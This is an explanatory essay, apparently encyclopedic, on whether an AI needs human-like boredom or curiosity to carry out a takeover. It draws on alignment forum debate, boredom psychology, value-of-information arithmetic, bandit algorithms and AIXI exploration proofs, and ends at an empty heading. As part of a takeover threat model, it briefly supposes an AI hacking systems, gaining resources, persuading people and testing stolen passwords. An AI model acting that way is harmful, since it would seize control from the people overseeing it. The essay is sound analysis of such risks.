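# Are human-like drives such as boredom and curiosity necessary for an AI to carry out a takeover?

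## What exactly is the claim, and who makes it?

In an AI takeover, an artificial intelligence gains lasting control over human affairs despite human resistance. People who study the risk disagree about what abilities and what kind of mind such a system would need, including whether it would need boredom and curiosity. These drives lead people to drop stale activities and look for new ones, which helps them get through long projects that nobody can plan in advance. Some people infer that an AI without these drives would get stuck on such projects and so could not take over.

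Jessica Taylor stated this inference plainly in the comments under *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, an essay Taylor posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 December 2023. Taylor is a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay is about alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want, and mentions boredom only in passing. It largely restates Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of the problem. Yudkowsky had used boredom as an example of a human value, which Taylor thought was a poor example because boredom is "instrumental to other values". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked what that meant, given that people simply find boredom unpleasant. Taylor answered that boredom makes people explore, and that exploring leads them to useful things such as paid work, ways to show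 their ability, and company. Taylor does not worry about a takeover by an AI that "fails to get bored, but is otherwise basically similar to humans", because it would be "ineffective at accomplishing open-ended things".

Taylor offered no experiment in support, and the qualification narrows the claim to an AI that is a human mind without boredom. Human planning and attention developed alongside boredom and may well depend on it, so removing boredom could leave a gap that nothing else fills. A system with a different design need not have that gap. A person who cannot feel pain is likely to burn a hand on an oven, but the oven can avoid overheating without feeling pain because it has a thermostat. Taylor's claim does not cover an AI with a similar mechanism, such as one that logs its attempts and checks every hour whether they are making progress.

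The wording leaves two other gaps. An AI that never got bored might still be curious, and curiosity would also draw it away from a dead end. "Ineffective" is also weaker than "unable", because an ineffective AI that runs day and night in thousands of copies may eventually succeed.

It is also unclear how many real systems fit the description. Another commenter under *A case for AI alignment being difficult* objected that large language models, which learn by predicting human text, simulate the people who wrote it and so have roughly human agency. Taylor agreed that they approximate human agency, but had doubts about how fast and how independently they do so. A system that imitates people may also imitate their habit of giving up on dead ends, in which case it would not behave like an AI that fails to get bored.

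Taylor softened the position later in the thread, after Byrnes replied that a developer would want boredom early on and could then let it fade. Taylor granted that instincts such as curiosity help most at the beginning of life, and that an agent can learn them over time as instrumental goals, which are pursued for the sake of something else. Taylor left open whether an AI with learned strategies in place of innate curiosity would be a problem for human values. Given this concession, the absence of an inborn drive is not much reassurance unless one also knows that the AI has not learned a substitute.

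### The terms

Several words in this debate have overlapping everyday meanings. A *drive*, here, is something an agent finds rewarding or unpleasant in itself, not as a means to something else, because evolution, its builders or its training made it so. For example, a person with a sweet tooth eats cake for the taste, not for the calories. *Boredom* is a state that signals that the present activity is no longer worth the effort and pushes the agent towards another, as when a train passenger puts down a magazine on the third reading and looks out of the window. Danckert (2023) similarly describes boredom in people as a signal that their mental engagement doesn't match what they want, which prompts them to act to correct the mismatch.

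*Novelty-seeking* means preferring what one has not tried or seen before, whether or not it serves any further goal. An example is a diner who always orders a dish they have never had, even when last week's was excellent. *Instrumental exploration* means trying new things only because the information should help with a goal the agent already has. Someone who has just moved to a town may behave much like the diner for the first week, trying four routes to work to find one that will save time every day, but then they stop experimenting.

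An *open-ended task* is one whose steps, and often whose useful sub-goals, nobody can list in advance. Opening a restaurant is open-ended, unlike assembling a flat-pack bookcase. *Stalling* on such a task means continuing with an approach that has stopped producing progress when there is a better one to find. A restaurant owner stalls, for example, by printing more and more leaflets when they no longer bring in customers and something else would. A *takeover-relevant task* is one that an AI would probably have to do well to gain lasting control against human resistance: breaking into computer systems, gaining resources, persuading people or doing AI research. The argument from boredom requires takeover-relevant tasks to overlap with the open-ended tasks on which an AI stalls, because stalling would not prevent a takeover that involved only tasks with known steps.

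### Three versions

Taylor's remark runs together three claims of rising strength:

1. Something must redirect effort when progress stops.
2. That something must be a drive.
3. The drive must resemble the human one.

Each claim presupposes the one above it, but support for one claim is not support for those below it. The restaurant owner with the leaflets clearly needs something to prompt a change of course. That could be something other than a drive, such as an accountant who points at the figures, a rule adopted at the start (new menu if takings fall three months running), or a calculation of what a different menu might bring in. Anyone who claims that a drive is necessary must claim that no such arrangement would be enough, alone or in combination. Anyone who claims that the drive must be human-like must add that it has to respond to roughly the things that bore or interest people.

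Human-like drives are necessary only under the second and third claims. Under the second, they need only be loosely human-like. The agent must find staleness unpleasant or newness rewarding, as people do, but the details may differ.

Yudkowsky accepts the first claim and rejects the second. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. It uses some of its resources to look for better methods and the rest on the best method found so far, and it searches less as searching yields less. It changes course when there is something to gain, without ever getting bored. In his view, humans are different because exploring was useful in their evolution and they came to want it for its own sake.

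*Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) makes a proposal closer to the second claim. It recommends that an autonomous agent have a "built in fatigue process" to prevent it from pursuing any one goal obsessively. As fatigue sets in, the agent becomes less able to hold back its competing goals and more responsive to its surroundings, so it switches goals more often. This addresses a somewhat different problem from stalling, since the fatigue should act even when the goal is important and the agent is making progress. The proposal is also meant for an agent with many conflicting goals. The paper gives a reason to want some mechanism that divides effort among them, but a timetable does that too, and the case for fatigue in particular rests on an analogy with human self-control.

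Bogdan (2023) proposes a much bolder hypothesis, that "only systems which can be bored are intelligent". Bogdan works on neuromorphic information processing (computing modelled on nervous systems) at Leipzig University, and offers the hypothesis as an impulse for thought, leaving the investigations for later. The paper is therefore not evidence that the hypothesis is true.

How much the thesis asserts depends on what counts as boredom. The University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé* describes the work of the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou, who holds that boredom is a functional mechanism that does not depend on specific features of the human brain. On this view, animals get bored, and certain autonomous AI systems could in future. A broad enough functional definition would even count a rule that switches methods after ten failures as boredom. Bogdan's hypothesis would then be close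 to the first claim, which hardly anyone would dispute. Keeping the three claims separate avoids this problem, however boredom is defined.

### Where and when the drive would be needed

An agent may need something during training that it no longer needs in use. In a later comment, Taylor puts curiosity at least partly in this category. If a novelty drive matters only in training, a finished AI could lack one and still be good at open-ended work. Developers would then need the drive to train such a system, but checking the finished system for signs of boredom would be a poor way to judge what it could do.

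The redirecting can happen in the agent or in a search process around it. A stubborn scientist may spend thirty years on a hopeless theory while the field moves on, because funders, journals and younger colleagues turn to other theories. For an AI model, the surrounding process is often a *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts and a search procedure. A harness can start a hundred attempts, stop the ones that make no progress and give their computing time to the rest, without the model having to detect in any attempt that it is stuck. A model may therefore stall on a project when run alone but complete it inside a good harness. Whether "the AI" stalls can depend on whether the term includes the harness.

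### What would count as evidence

The claim that something must redirect effort would gain support if agents that were capable in every other way reliably stalled when nothing in or around them reacted to a lack of progress. A system that completed long, open-ended projects without ever changing course would count against the claim, though it would probably have been lucky in its first approach, or its projects would have been less open-ended than they looked.

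The claim that a drive is necessary is easier to refute than to support. One clear case of a system completing an open-ended project with no taste for novelty and no aversion to staleness would refute it. To support it, an experimenter would have to remove the drive from an otherwise unchanged agent, show that the agent stalls, and then show that better planning, better memory and outside supervision all fail to get it going again. Evidence that a drive helps is not enough. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018), agents with a boredom mechanism consistently outperformed other curious agents at learning a model of their world. This is evidence that boredom can make learning more efficient, but the other agents were curious too, so the experiment compared one kind of drive with another. It also concerned only learning, which leaves open what an agent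 needs once it is trained.

The claim is hard to refute in practice because it is hard to show that a system has no drive. Training shapes a modern AI's motives, and developers do not write them line by line, so a taste for novelty could arise without anyone intending it. Watching the system explore will not settle the matter, because any efficient search of unfamiliar ground avoids covering the same spot twice, which looks from outside like boredom with that spot. A better test is whether the system still explores when the information it would gain is no longer useful. A diner who seeks novelty for its own sake still orders the unfamiliar dish on the last evening before moving abroad, but a commuter who tries new roads only to find a better route takes the usual one in the last week before retirement.

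Testing the claim that the drive must resemble the human one requires comparing agents with different drives, and *In Praise of Boredom* contains a reason to take the claim seriously. Human boredom is selective. People tire of replaying the same level of a video game, even if the pixels are slightly recoloured, but they do not want to get bored with breathing. An agent with a cruder drive might treat every new shade as a discovery and watch a screen of changing colours indefinitely. The claim would gain support if agents with crude drives got stuck in this way and only those with something like human selectivity succeeded, and it would lose support if an agent succeeded with a very different drive.

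### Competence and motive

All three claims are about whether an AI without boredom or curiosity would be competent enough to carry out a takeover. A different argument holds that an AI without a human-like drive for dominance would have no motive to attempt one. A commenter under *A case for AI alignment being difficult* makes the related point that evolution gave people selfish drives that AI systems do not have to share. An AI could have either the ability or the motive without the other, so refuting one argument does not refute the other.

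Boredom also comes up in discussions of an AI's motives, which are easy to confuse with Taylor's claim about competence. *Won’t it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers readers who suppose that an AI bent on making tiny titanium cubes would eventually tire of them. It replies that an AI will not, by default, experience boredom. Those readers expect the AI to get bored with its goal, whereas Taylor's AI fails because it never gets bored with a method. Another page of the supplement, *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also concerns motive, and considers whether developers could make an AI that cannot be bothered to take over. Elpidorou (2021), in *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, worries instead that boredom in a superintelligent machine could itself be a source of danger. *How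 human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses how closely an AI's motivations must resemble ours for it to be safe, which may be more or less closely than competence requires.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AIs lack boredom by default, and Taylor's remark were true of AIs of every design, then the default AI would be too ineffective to take over, and much of the alarm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be misplaced. Yudkowsky can avoid this conclusion only if an agent can explore well enough without boredom.

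## What does boredom do for people and animals?

Whether an AI could manage without boredom depends partly on what boredom does for people and animals. Functional accounts explain boredom by the purpose it serves.

### An alarm and a push

Elpidorou describes boredom as an alarm followed by a push. The alarm goes off when a situation is less engaging than a person expects, and the push moves the person to leave and do something else. For example, a student twenty minutes into a dull lecture notices that nothing is sinking in and starts planning to slip out at the break. The push is neither good nor bad in itself, since the student could go to the library or to the pub.

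From this account Elpidorou concludes that autonomous learning agents need boredom. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent that learns on its own will sometimes end up in unsatisfactory situations.
2. Unless something makes it notice and leave, it will stay there. It might find one stimulus endlessly amusing, learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle without a plan.
3. Boredom is the function of noticing such situations and moving on.
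4. Therefore the agent needs boredom.

The first two steps show only that the agent needs something to perform the function. The third step introduces boredom by definition. Elpidorou holds that "boredom just is a specific function", so any agent that performs the function is bored. On a loose reading, this includes a warehouse robot that gives up on a blocked aisle after three attempts. On that reading, the need for boredom is no obstacle to a takeover, because a developer who adds a progress check to an AI has also added boredom.

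*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) sets a stricter standard. An agent capable of boredom must have a desired level of cognitive engagement, monitor its current level and compare the two. Engagement here means at least a willingness to make an effort and deliberate attempts to get meaning or information from something in pursuit of a goal. The warehouse robot counts failed attempts but has no expectations about engagement, so it does not meet this standard. But if boredom requires all this, the second step no longer leads to the conclusion, because an agent can find out that it is stuck by measuring its progress, whatever its level of engagement.

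The examples in the second step also apply only to a particular kind of agent. Only an agent that enjoys stimulation can enjoy one stimulus forever, and an agent with an unfinished goal has a reason not to sit idle. Elpidorou is more cautious about actual machines than about the general principle, and says it would be foolish to claim that machines will necessarily experience boredom.

### What else one could be doing

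Another group of theories explains boredom by opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a person gives up by carrying on with a task. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) try to explain why some tasks feel like hard work and why people get worse at them over time. They argue that certain mental systems can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means forgoing another, and that the feeling of effort results from weighing these costs and benefits. A rival explanation is that the mind uses up a physical resource.

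*Inattention over time-on-task* applies the same account to boredom. Persisting with a task generally becomes less valuable over time while the alternatives become more valuable, and boredom signals that the person is giving up more by staying. An office worker who has been checking invoices since nine may be bored by eleven despite having plenty of energy left, because by then the unanswered messages are worth more attention than the next invoice.

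Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, put this into mathematical form. They distinguish boredom from mental fatigue. In their model, fatigue signals the value of pausing to think through what one already knows, and boredom signals the value of going out to learn something new. The total value of an action is the sum of two parts:

total value = expected reward + value of information

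The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses. Agrawal and colleagues approximate it as the product of gain and need. Gain is how much the information would improve a choice, and need reflects how often the agent expects to face that choice again. Someone who has just moved to a town has much more need to find out about a second restaurant than a tourist who is there for one evening.

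Their example can be pictured as two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and in every round its payout goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. Its expected payout stays at 0, so a player who considers only the expected reward will never try it. But the longer the player ignores it, the further its payout may have drifted. After two rounds there is a one-in-four chance that it pays more than 1. After a hundred rounds the chance is about 46 per cent, and there is nearly a one-in-five chance that it pays 10 or more. Trying it once pays 1 less on average than the steady machine, but the player can stay with it if the payout is high and go back if it is low, so at some point trying it is worth more than another certain 1.

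The player's boredom with the steady machine grows as the value of checking the other one grows. An agent that could calculate that value would not need to feel bored. Agrawal and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly is usually impractical, though many rough substitutes exist.

### Giving up points to escape boredom

In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), Geana, Wilson and colleagues tested the connection between boredom and information in three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. In the first, 25 students played 24 games of 30 rounds each. In every round they guessed which number between 0 and 100 a computer would produce next, and earned more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so students could learn to guess better. In others the numbers were completely random, so there was nothing to learn. In the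 rest the computer showed the number before the student guessed, so a perfect score took no thought.

The students rated their boredom as they played. The games that gave away the answer bored them most, followed by the random games and then the learnable ones. They were less bored where their errors were changing more, and this explained about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked. Games could last up to 100 rounds, but nobody finished one. The students stayed longest in the learnable games and soon left those that revealed the answer, even though these awarded the most points and a bonus of up to $7 depended on performance.

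A player who cared only about points would have stayed in the easy games for all 100 rounds. The students gave up reward for information of little obvious use, which suggests a real drive. Geana and colleagues note that trying more games might have helped the students recognise and quit the random ones sooner. They also suggest that people have acquired a general bias towards exploring because there is much more to discover outside the laboratory. The experiment supports the idea that boredom makes people explore, but it doesn't support the idea that an agent must get bored to do well, since boredom made the students lose points in the easy games.

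The third experiment shows how imprecise boredom can be as a signal in humans. Forty students spent twenty minutes choosing between two virtual slot machines, one less familiar than the other, and knew what they would do afterwards. Those who expected an interesting video found the game more boring than those who expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Students who were more bored also tried the less familiar machine more often, at least in the longer games. But the video did not make that machine a better bet, so it would not affect a correct calculation of the value of information within the game.

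### More than a taste for novelty

Danckert and Elpidorou collect several findings that complicate the functional account of boredom, including the idea that it is simply a need for novelty. New experiences do not always relieve boredom. A speech in an unfamiliar language is full of new sounds but soon becomes tedious, while a regular family meal can be absorbing. Opportunity cost does not fully explain boredom either, because effort and fatigue also signal rising opportunity costs but feel different from boredom.

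Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study in which people sat with only their thoughts. Some were in an empty room, and others were in a room with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that the experimenters had told them not to touch. The people in the second room were more bored. An opportunity-cost model predicts this, but Danckert and Elpidorou offer another explanation, that seeing the puzzle raised people's expectations of how engaged they would be.

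On their account, boredom signals that a person has left a "Goldilocks" zone of engagement. They suggest that it responds both to errors in a person's predictions and to how quickly those errors are changing. People would then get bored with monotony, where there is nothing left to predict, and with noise, where their predictions never improve. This would help solve a puzzle for theories in which the brain always tries to reduce its prediction errors. If the brain did only that, people should be content to sit in a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

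The proposal bears on the claim that an AI's drive must resemble the human one. An agent that got bored whenever its predictions stopped improving would eventually turn away from a screen of randomly changing colours, while one that simply sought novelty might keep watching forever. The first agent would not need to share human ideas of what is meaningful. Those ideas do affect what bores people, however, and Danckert and Elpidorou leave what counts as leaving the zone to further research.

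### When motivation fails

Some brain injuries leave people able to think and move but with little inclination to do anything. Doctors call this apathy, or abulia when a person starts few actions, takes no interest in the surroundings and shows little spontaneous emotion. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes on both sides of the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain. He recovered physically within days, his IQ was normal and he was not depressed. But KD, who had been outgoing, lost his job and did not get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, yet after moving flat he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". He asked no questions in conversation and spent most of the day at home, waiting for his flatmates to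 come back and cook.

Adam and colleagues traced much of this to insensitivity to reward. In one test, people could earn more by moving their eyes in anticipation of a green light, but risked a small fine if they moved too soon. Healthy volunteers moved early in 42 per cent of trials and KD in 8 per cent. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the body converts into the brain chemical dopamine, his rate rose from 14 per cent at the start of the session to 43 per cent by the end. A second drug, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, worked even better, and his everyday motivation and social life improved.

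KD stayed in an unsatisfactory situation, as the argument from boredom predicts for an agent that doesn't get bored, but he had lost far more than a taste for novelty. Money, music and company no longer moved him much either, so he had little reason to do anything, old or new. The medical definition of apathy makes it hard to isolate the effect of lost curiosity. According to *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy*, apathy has three dimensions (fewer self-initiated actions, less inquisitiveness and emotional indifference), and a diagnosis requires impairment in at least two. A patient who had lost only curiosity would not qualify. Someone who still wanted money and company but never tired of anything would be a much better test of whether people need boredom.

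Experiments on mice have the same limitation. Mice bred to be unable to make dopamine starve within 30 days of birth unless they receive daily injections of levodopa. *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* attributes their lack of goal-directed behaviour to a weaker motivation to obtain reward. After the experimenters restored dopamine signalling to one region of the brain, the mice pressed a lever for rewards as much as normal mice did, even when each reward took many presses.

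In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* (Fujita, Hagino and colleagues, 2017), the mice had hardly any dopamine left three days after their last injection. They still went to soft food about as often as normal mice and spent about as long eating, but they ate less. They also have difficulty with hard pellets, so weak motivation may not fully explain why they starve. The same group had earlier found that such mice become hyperactive in an unfamiliar place, but this is not necessarily curiosity. In their home cages, the mice reared up on their hind legs much less than normal mice, which do so as they explore the walls. Still, a lack of novelty-seeking cannot explain why a mouse starves with food in its cage.

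KD's case is good evidence that an agent with no motivation will do very little. But an AI that pursues a goal is already motivated to act, whether or not it can get bored.

### What boredom costs

Boredom is a handicap in work that is monotonous but necessary. Danckert and Elpidorou describe a study in which people rated their boredom during a long attention test. Early lapses of attention predicted later boredom, and later in the test boredom also predicted further lapses, so each seems to worsen the other. A machine that never gets bored has an advantage in such work. Danckert and Elpidorou expect robots capable of boredom to be "less efficient workers, but more independent learners".

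Boredom can also make people abandon things that are worth finishing. Agrawal and colleagues cite research that links it to higher staff turnover. The last months of a long project may consist mostly of checking and tidying. The person doing this work learns very little from it, but the project's success may depend on it. An agent that leaves whenever there is nothing more to learn would quit too early, much as the Princeton students left their best-paid games.

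The urge to escape boredom can override people's preferences. In another study that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people alone in an empty room gave themselves electric shocks they had earlier said they would pay to avoid. In related experiments, bored participants shocked themselves more often than sad ones.

Some people get bored much more easily than others. *The Good of Boredom* (Elpidorou, 2017) cites studies that link boredom proneness to anger, aggression, depression and anxiety. People who are prone to boredom also tend to have poor self-control. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with both traits tended to break social distancing rules, even a year after it began. These are correlations, and poor self-control may itself lead to boredom by making it harder to stay engaged.

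Boredom-prone people feel bored more often and more intensely than others, but they struggle to start on anything better, a problem that Danckert and Elpidorou call a "failure to launch". This suggests that boredom alone is not enough to make an agent change what it is doing. One possible explanation they consider is that boredom-prone people misjudge rewards or fail to keep track of their progress towards a goal. If so, these people would need a more accurate sense of progress, which stronger boredom would not give them.

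## Can an agent explore by calculation alone?

The main argument that an AI doesn't need boredom or curiosity is that it could calculate when something new is worth trying. An agent can usually get more of whatever it wants by learning more about its options, so it has a reason to explore even if discovery gives it no pleasure.

### What information is worth

Suppose an agent can either choose between several options now or find something out first. If it chooses now, it picks the option with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. If it finds something out first, it can make a different choice for each thing it might learn. The value of information is the difference in expected payoff between the two. Writing *e* for a possible finding and *a* for an option:

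value of information = Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ E[payoff of *a* given *e*] − maxₐ E[payoff of *a*]

The first term is the value of the best option given each possible finding, averaged over the findings. The second is the value of the best option given what the agent already knows. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of checking the weather forecast before deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

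Information that takes no time or resources to get never has negative value. After learning something, an agent can still do whatever it would have done otherwise, and it gains whenever there is some chance that the finding will change its choice. Philosophers usually credit the proof to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, but Pettigrew points out that Janina Hosiasson had already published it in 1931. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms found a version in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

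An agent that explores usually has to give up something else it could be doing. Suppose one machine gives 10 points every turn. The agent has never tried a second machine, which gives either 30 points every turn or nothing every turn, and it estimates a 20 per cent chance that the machine gives 30. The second machine's expected reward is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points a turn, so an agent that looked only one turn ahead would never choose it.

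An agent that plans for N turns gets 10N points if it stays with the first machine. If it tests the second machine on the first turn, it has a 20 per cent chance of getting 30 points on all N turns. Otherwise it gets nothing on the first turn, goes back, and collects 10 points on each of the remaining N − 1. Its expected total is:

0.2 × 30N + 0.8 × 10(N − 1) = 14N − 8

With only one turn, testing yields 6 points and the other plan yields 10. With two turns, both plans yield 20. With three turns, testing yields more, 34 points against 30, and over a hundred turns it yields 1,392 against 1,000.

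The extra points come from the value of information. An agent that knew which kind of machine it had would expect 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points a turn, so the knowledge is worth 4 points more than the certain 10 on every turn that is left. The test loses 4 points once, on average, because the agent gives up a certain 10 for an average of 6. One further turn makes up that loss on average, and each turn after that gains the agent another 4 points on average.

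This agent tests the machine once, early on, and does not test it at all if only two turns are left. The points could stand for money, paperclips or computers under the agent's control. The longer the agent has to use what it learns, the more useful exploring is, so an AI with a distant goal has more reason to explore than one with an hour's work to do.

Skyrms lists the assumptions behind the proof, and two of them matter in practice. The first is that gathering information does not change the situation. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later but uses it up by lighting it to check. Similarly, an AI that tests a stolen password may set off an alarm. The second assumption is that the agent expects to learn correctly and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly from every result and then picks the worst option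 available. Information does not help such a person, and an AI that ignored its own test results would be in much the same position.

### Many options and noisy results

In the example, a single test gives the answer, but in most projects each attempt gives only a hint, as when a shop tries a new window display for a day and sells slightly more than usual. Mathematicians study this situation using *bandit problems*, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. An agent has a limited number of pulls on several slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. Each pull earns something and also reveals a little about that machine. The agent must therefore choose between using the best option known so far and testing others that may be better, which is called the explore-exploit trade-off.

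One standard method, the *upper confidence bound* rule, gives each machine a score and always plays the machine with the highest. The website Missing Chapters gives the formula:

score = average payout so far + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the total number of pulls, nᵢ is the number of pulls of this machine, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that sets how much the player explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player pulls this machine and slowly grows while the player pulls others.

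Suppose machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over 90 pulls and machine B an average of 0.5 over 10 pulls. If c is 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 and B scores 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the player switches to B, even though B has paid less on average. If B goes on paying 0.5, its bonus shrinks, and after about 35 more pulls the player returns to A. The player has only compared two numbers, though an onlooker might think it had tired of A, tried B for a change and then lost interest in B too.

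### Doing the work without the feeling

Every rational agent faces the explore-exploit trade-off, but Yudkowsky argues in his 2009 essay on boredom that a rational agent need not get bored, because boredom is only one way to handle the trade-off and not the most efficient one. For an agent with no taste for novelty, trying something new will usually be worth less than using the best method it has found. Such an agent can also do much of its exploring by thinking, without trying everything out. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate more repetition as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. If so, human boredom roughly follows the calculation in the example, where a test is worth less when fewer turns remain.

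*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the argument at greater length. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can investigate things because it expects the answers to be useful, even if it takes no delight in discovery. They therefore call it a false dilemma to say that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, must either delight in discovery or never learn anything and fail for lack of some crucial fact.

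One objection to exploring by calculation alone is that people often can't tell in advance what will be useful. Someone might notice an odd patch of earth, dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure, though no calculation about that patch would have justified the digging. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution shaped people's instincts about what to investigate through past successes. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes a person very curious and a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about whether their hand is still attached. Another kind of mind could study the same successes, form a general concept of information that proves valuable for reasons that weren't obvious beforehand, and adopt a policy for seeking it. For example, it might investigate every squawk but check discoloured ground only when that takes little effort.

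Simple arithmetic is enough for such a policy. Suppose an agent has investigated fifty oddities, using 1 point's worth of resources on each. Forty-nine yielded nothing and one yielded 100 points. The average return is 2 points per oddity, so the agent should investigate the next one too, even though it has no idea what it will find and will probably find nothing. It can then refine the policy by noting which kinds of oddity were worth investigating. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would do this better than people do, because human curiosity is much older than science. For example, students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, though it has far more practical value than the story that Thor is angry.

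They treat boredom in the same way, with an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. If it had a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them over a million years, making every plausible kind of cheesecake and never repeating one. Once it could find only negligible improvements, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. To a person, the first phase would look like an extraordinary appetite for novelty and the second like an extraordinary lack of it, but the agent's preference would be the same in both. During the first phase it would also try every technology with the slightest chance of helping, so its technology would not stagnate either.

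The sudden and permanent switch depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's stated assumption that a cheesecake's tastiness stays the same once the agent has learned it. Few things that matter in a struggle for control would stay so constant, because human defenders change their passwords and reconsider their decisions. An agent in a changing world has to keep checking options it once rejected, as with the slot machine whose payout drifts, but that doesn't require boredom either.

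Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to explore by coldly calculating the value of information. But they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They are more confident that such instincts would not closely resemble human curiosity than that the AI would have none.

Their argument is a good reply to the claim that exploring without curiosity is impossible in principle. It is weaker as a prediction about any particular AI, because it assumes a superintelligence, which is by definition good at estimating what is worth knowing. A less capable system may estimate badly, and the same calculation can then keep it from exploring.

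### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

In the example with two machines, the agent thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the second machine was a good one. If that chance is p, testing pays when:

N > (1 − p) / 2p

For testing to be worthwhile, the agent needs more than two turns at a probability of 20 per cent, at least 50 at 1 per cent, and 5,000 at 0.01 per cent. If the agent is certain that the machine is worthless, no number of turns makes testing worthwhile.

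Now suppose that the machine is a good one, but an agent with 1,000 turns puts the chance of that at 0.01 per cent. It stays with the first machine and earns 10,000 points when it could have earned 30,000. Its calculation contains no error, yet it will never discover that the machine is good, because it could only learn this from the test it has decided against. The agent has stalled in the full sense, because of the same calculation that was supposed to prevent stalling.

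A taste for novelty would help this agent. If it enjoyed trying a new machine as much as gaining 10 points, it would run the test even with ten turns left, and would discover the 30 points a turn. A drive can protect an agent from its false beliefs because the drive doesn't depend on them. For example, a diner who always orders the unfamiliar dish will try it even without expecting it to be good.

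Mathematicians have studied how badly this can go wrong for AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as a model of perfect general intelligence. AIXI is not told which environment it is in, so it assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. These starting probabilities, called the *prior*, usually favour environments with short programs, and AIXI updates them as evidence comes in. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what calculation could achieve with unlimited computing power.

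Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible, at least on average, in every computable environment. Orseau proved him wrong in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and extended the result to any prior that is fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter write in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that such agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

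*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the problem with a much simpler agent that has two levers. The first always gives a reward of ½. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on, or always gives 0. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second lever always giving 0, and one quarter to it giving 1 from the start. It values reward at each step 10 per cent less than at the step before. At the start, trying the second lever once is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for staying with the first, so the agent tries it.

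But suppose the agent tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every world in which the lever has started paying by then, and the chance that it never pays rises to 102 in 103. One more try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The agent gets no evidence about the second lever while it pulls the first, so this comparison never changes and it never tries the second lever again. If that lever starts paying at step 200, the agent will never find out.

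Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a far worse case. They gave AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which makes it nearly certain that any departure from an arbitrary routine leads to "hell", meaning zero reward for ever. While AIXI keeps to the routine, a world with hell produces exactly the same observations as a world without it, so AIXI never becomes less sure of hell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI is 99 per cent sure of hell, it expects at most 0.01 from leaving the routine, so it will keep to any routine from which it expects more. On a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that gives any reward at all. When predicting binary digits, it can keep getting only a third right, even though tossing a coin would get half.

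These results apply to almost any agent that reasons from a prior in this way. The exceptions include agents that look further and further ahead as time passes, in worlds where they can always get back to where they were. Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, and a developer would have to build one deliberately. But they trace the problem to a more ordinary feature, valuing the present more than the future. An agent that does this has to start exploiting before it knows much, so it relies on its initial beliefs and explores too little to ever correct them.

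An agent that calculates perfectly can therefore still stall, which supports the view that an agent needs something more. But no other design offers a complete guarantee against stalling either. Lattimore and Hutter show that for any program that chooses its actions without randomness, someone could build an environment that runs a copy of the program, predicts its next action and rewards only the other actions. The program would earn nothing there, however curious or easily bored it was.

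### Repairs with and without a drive

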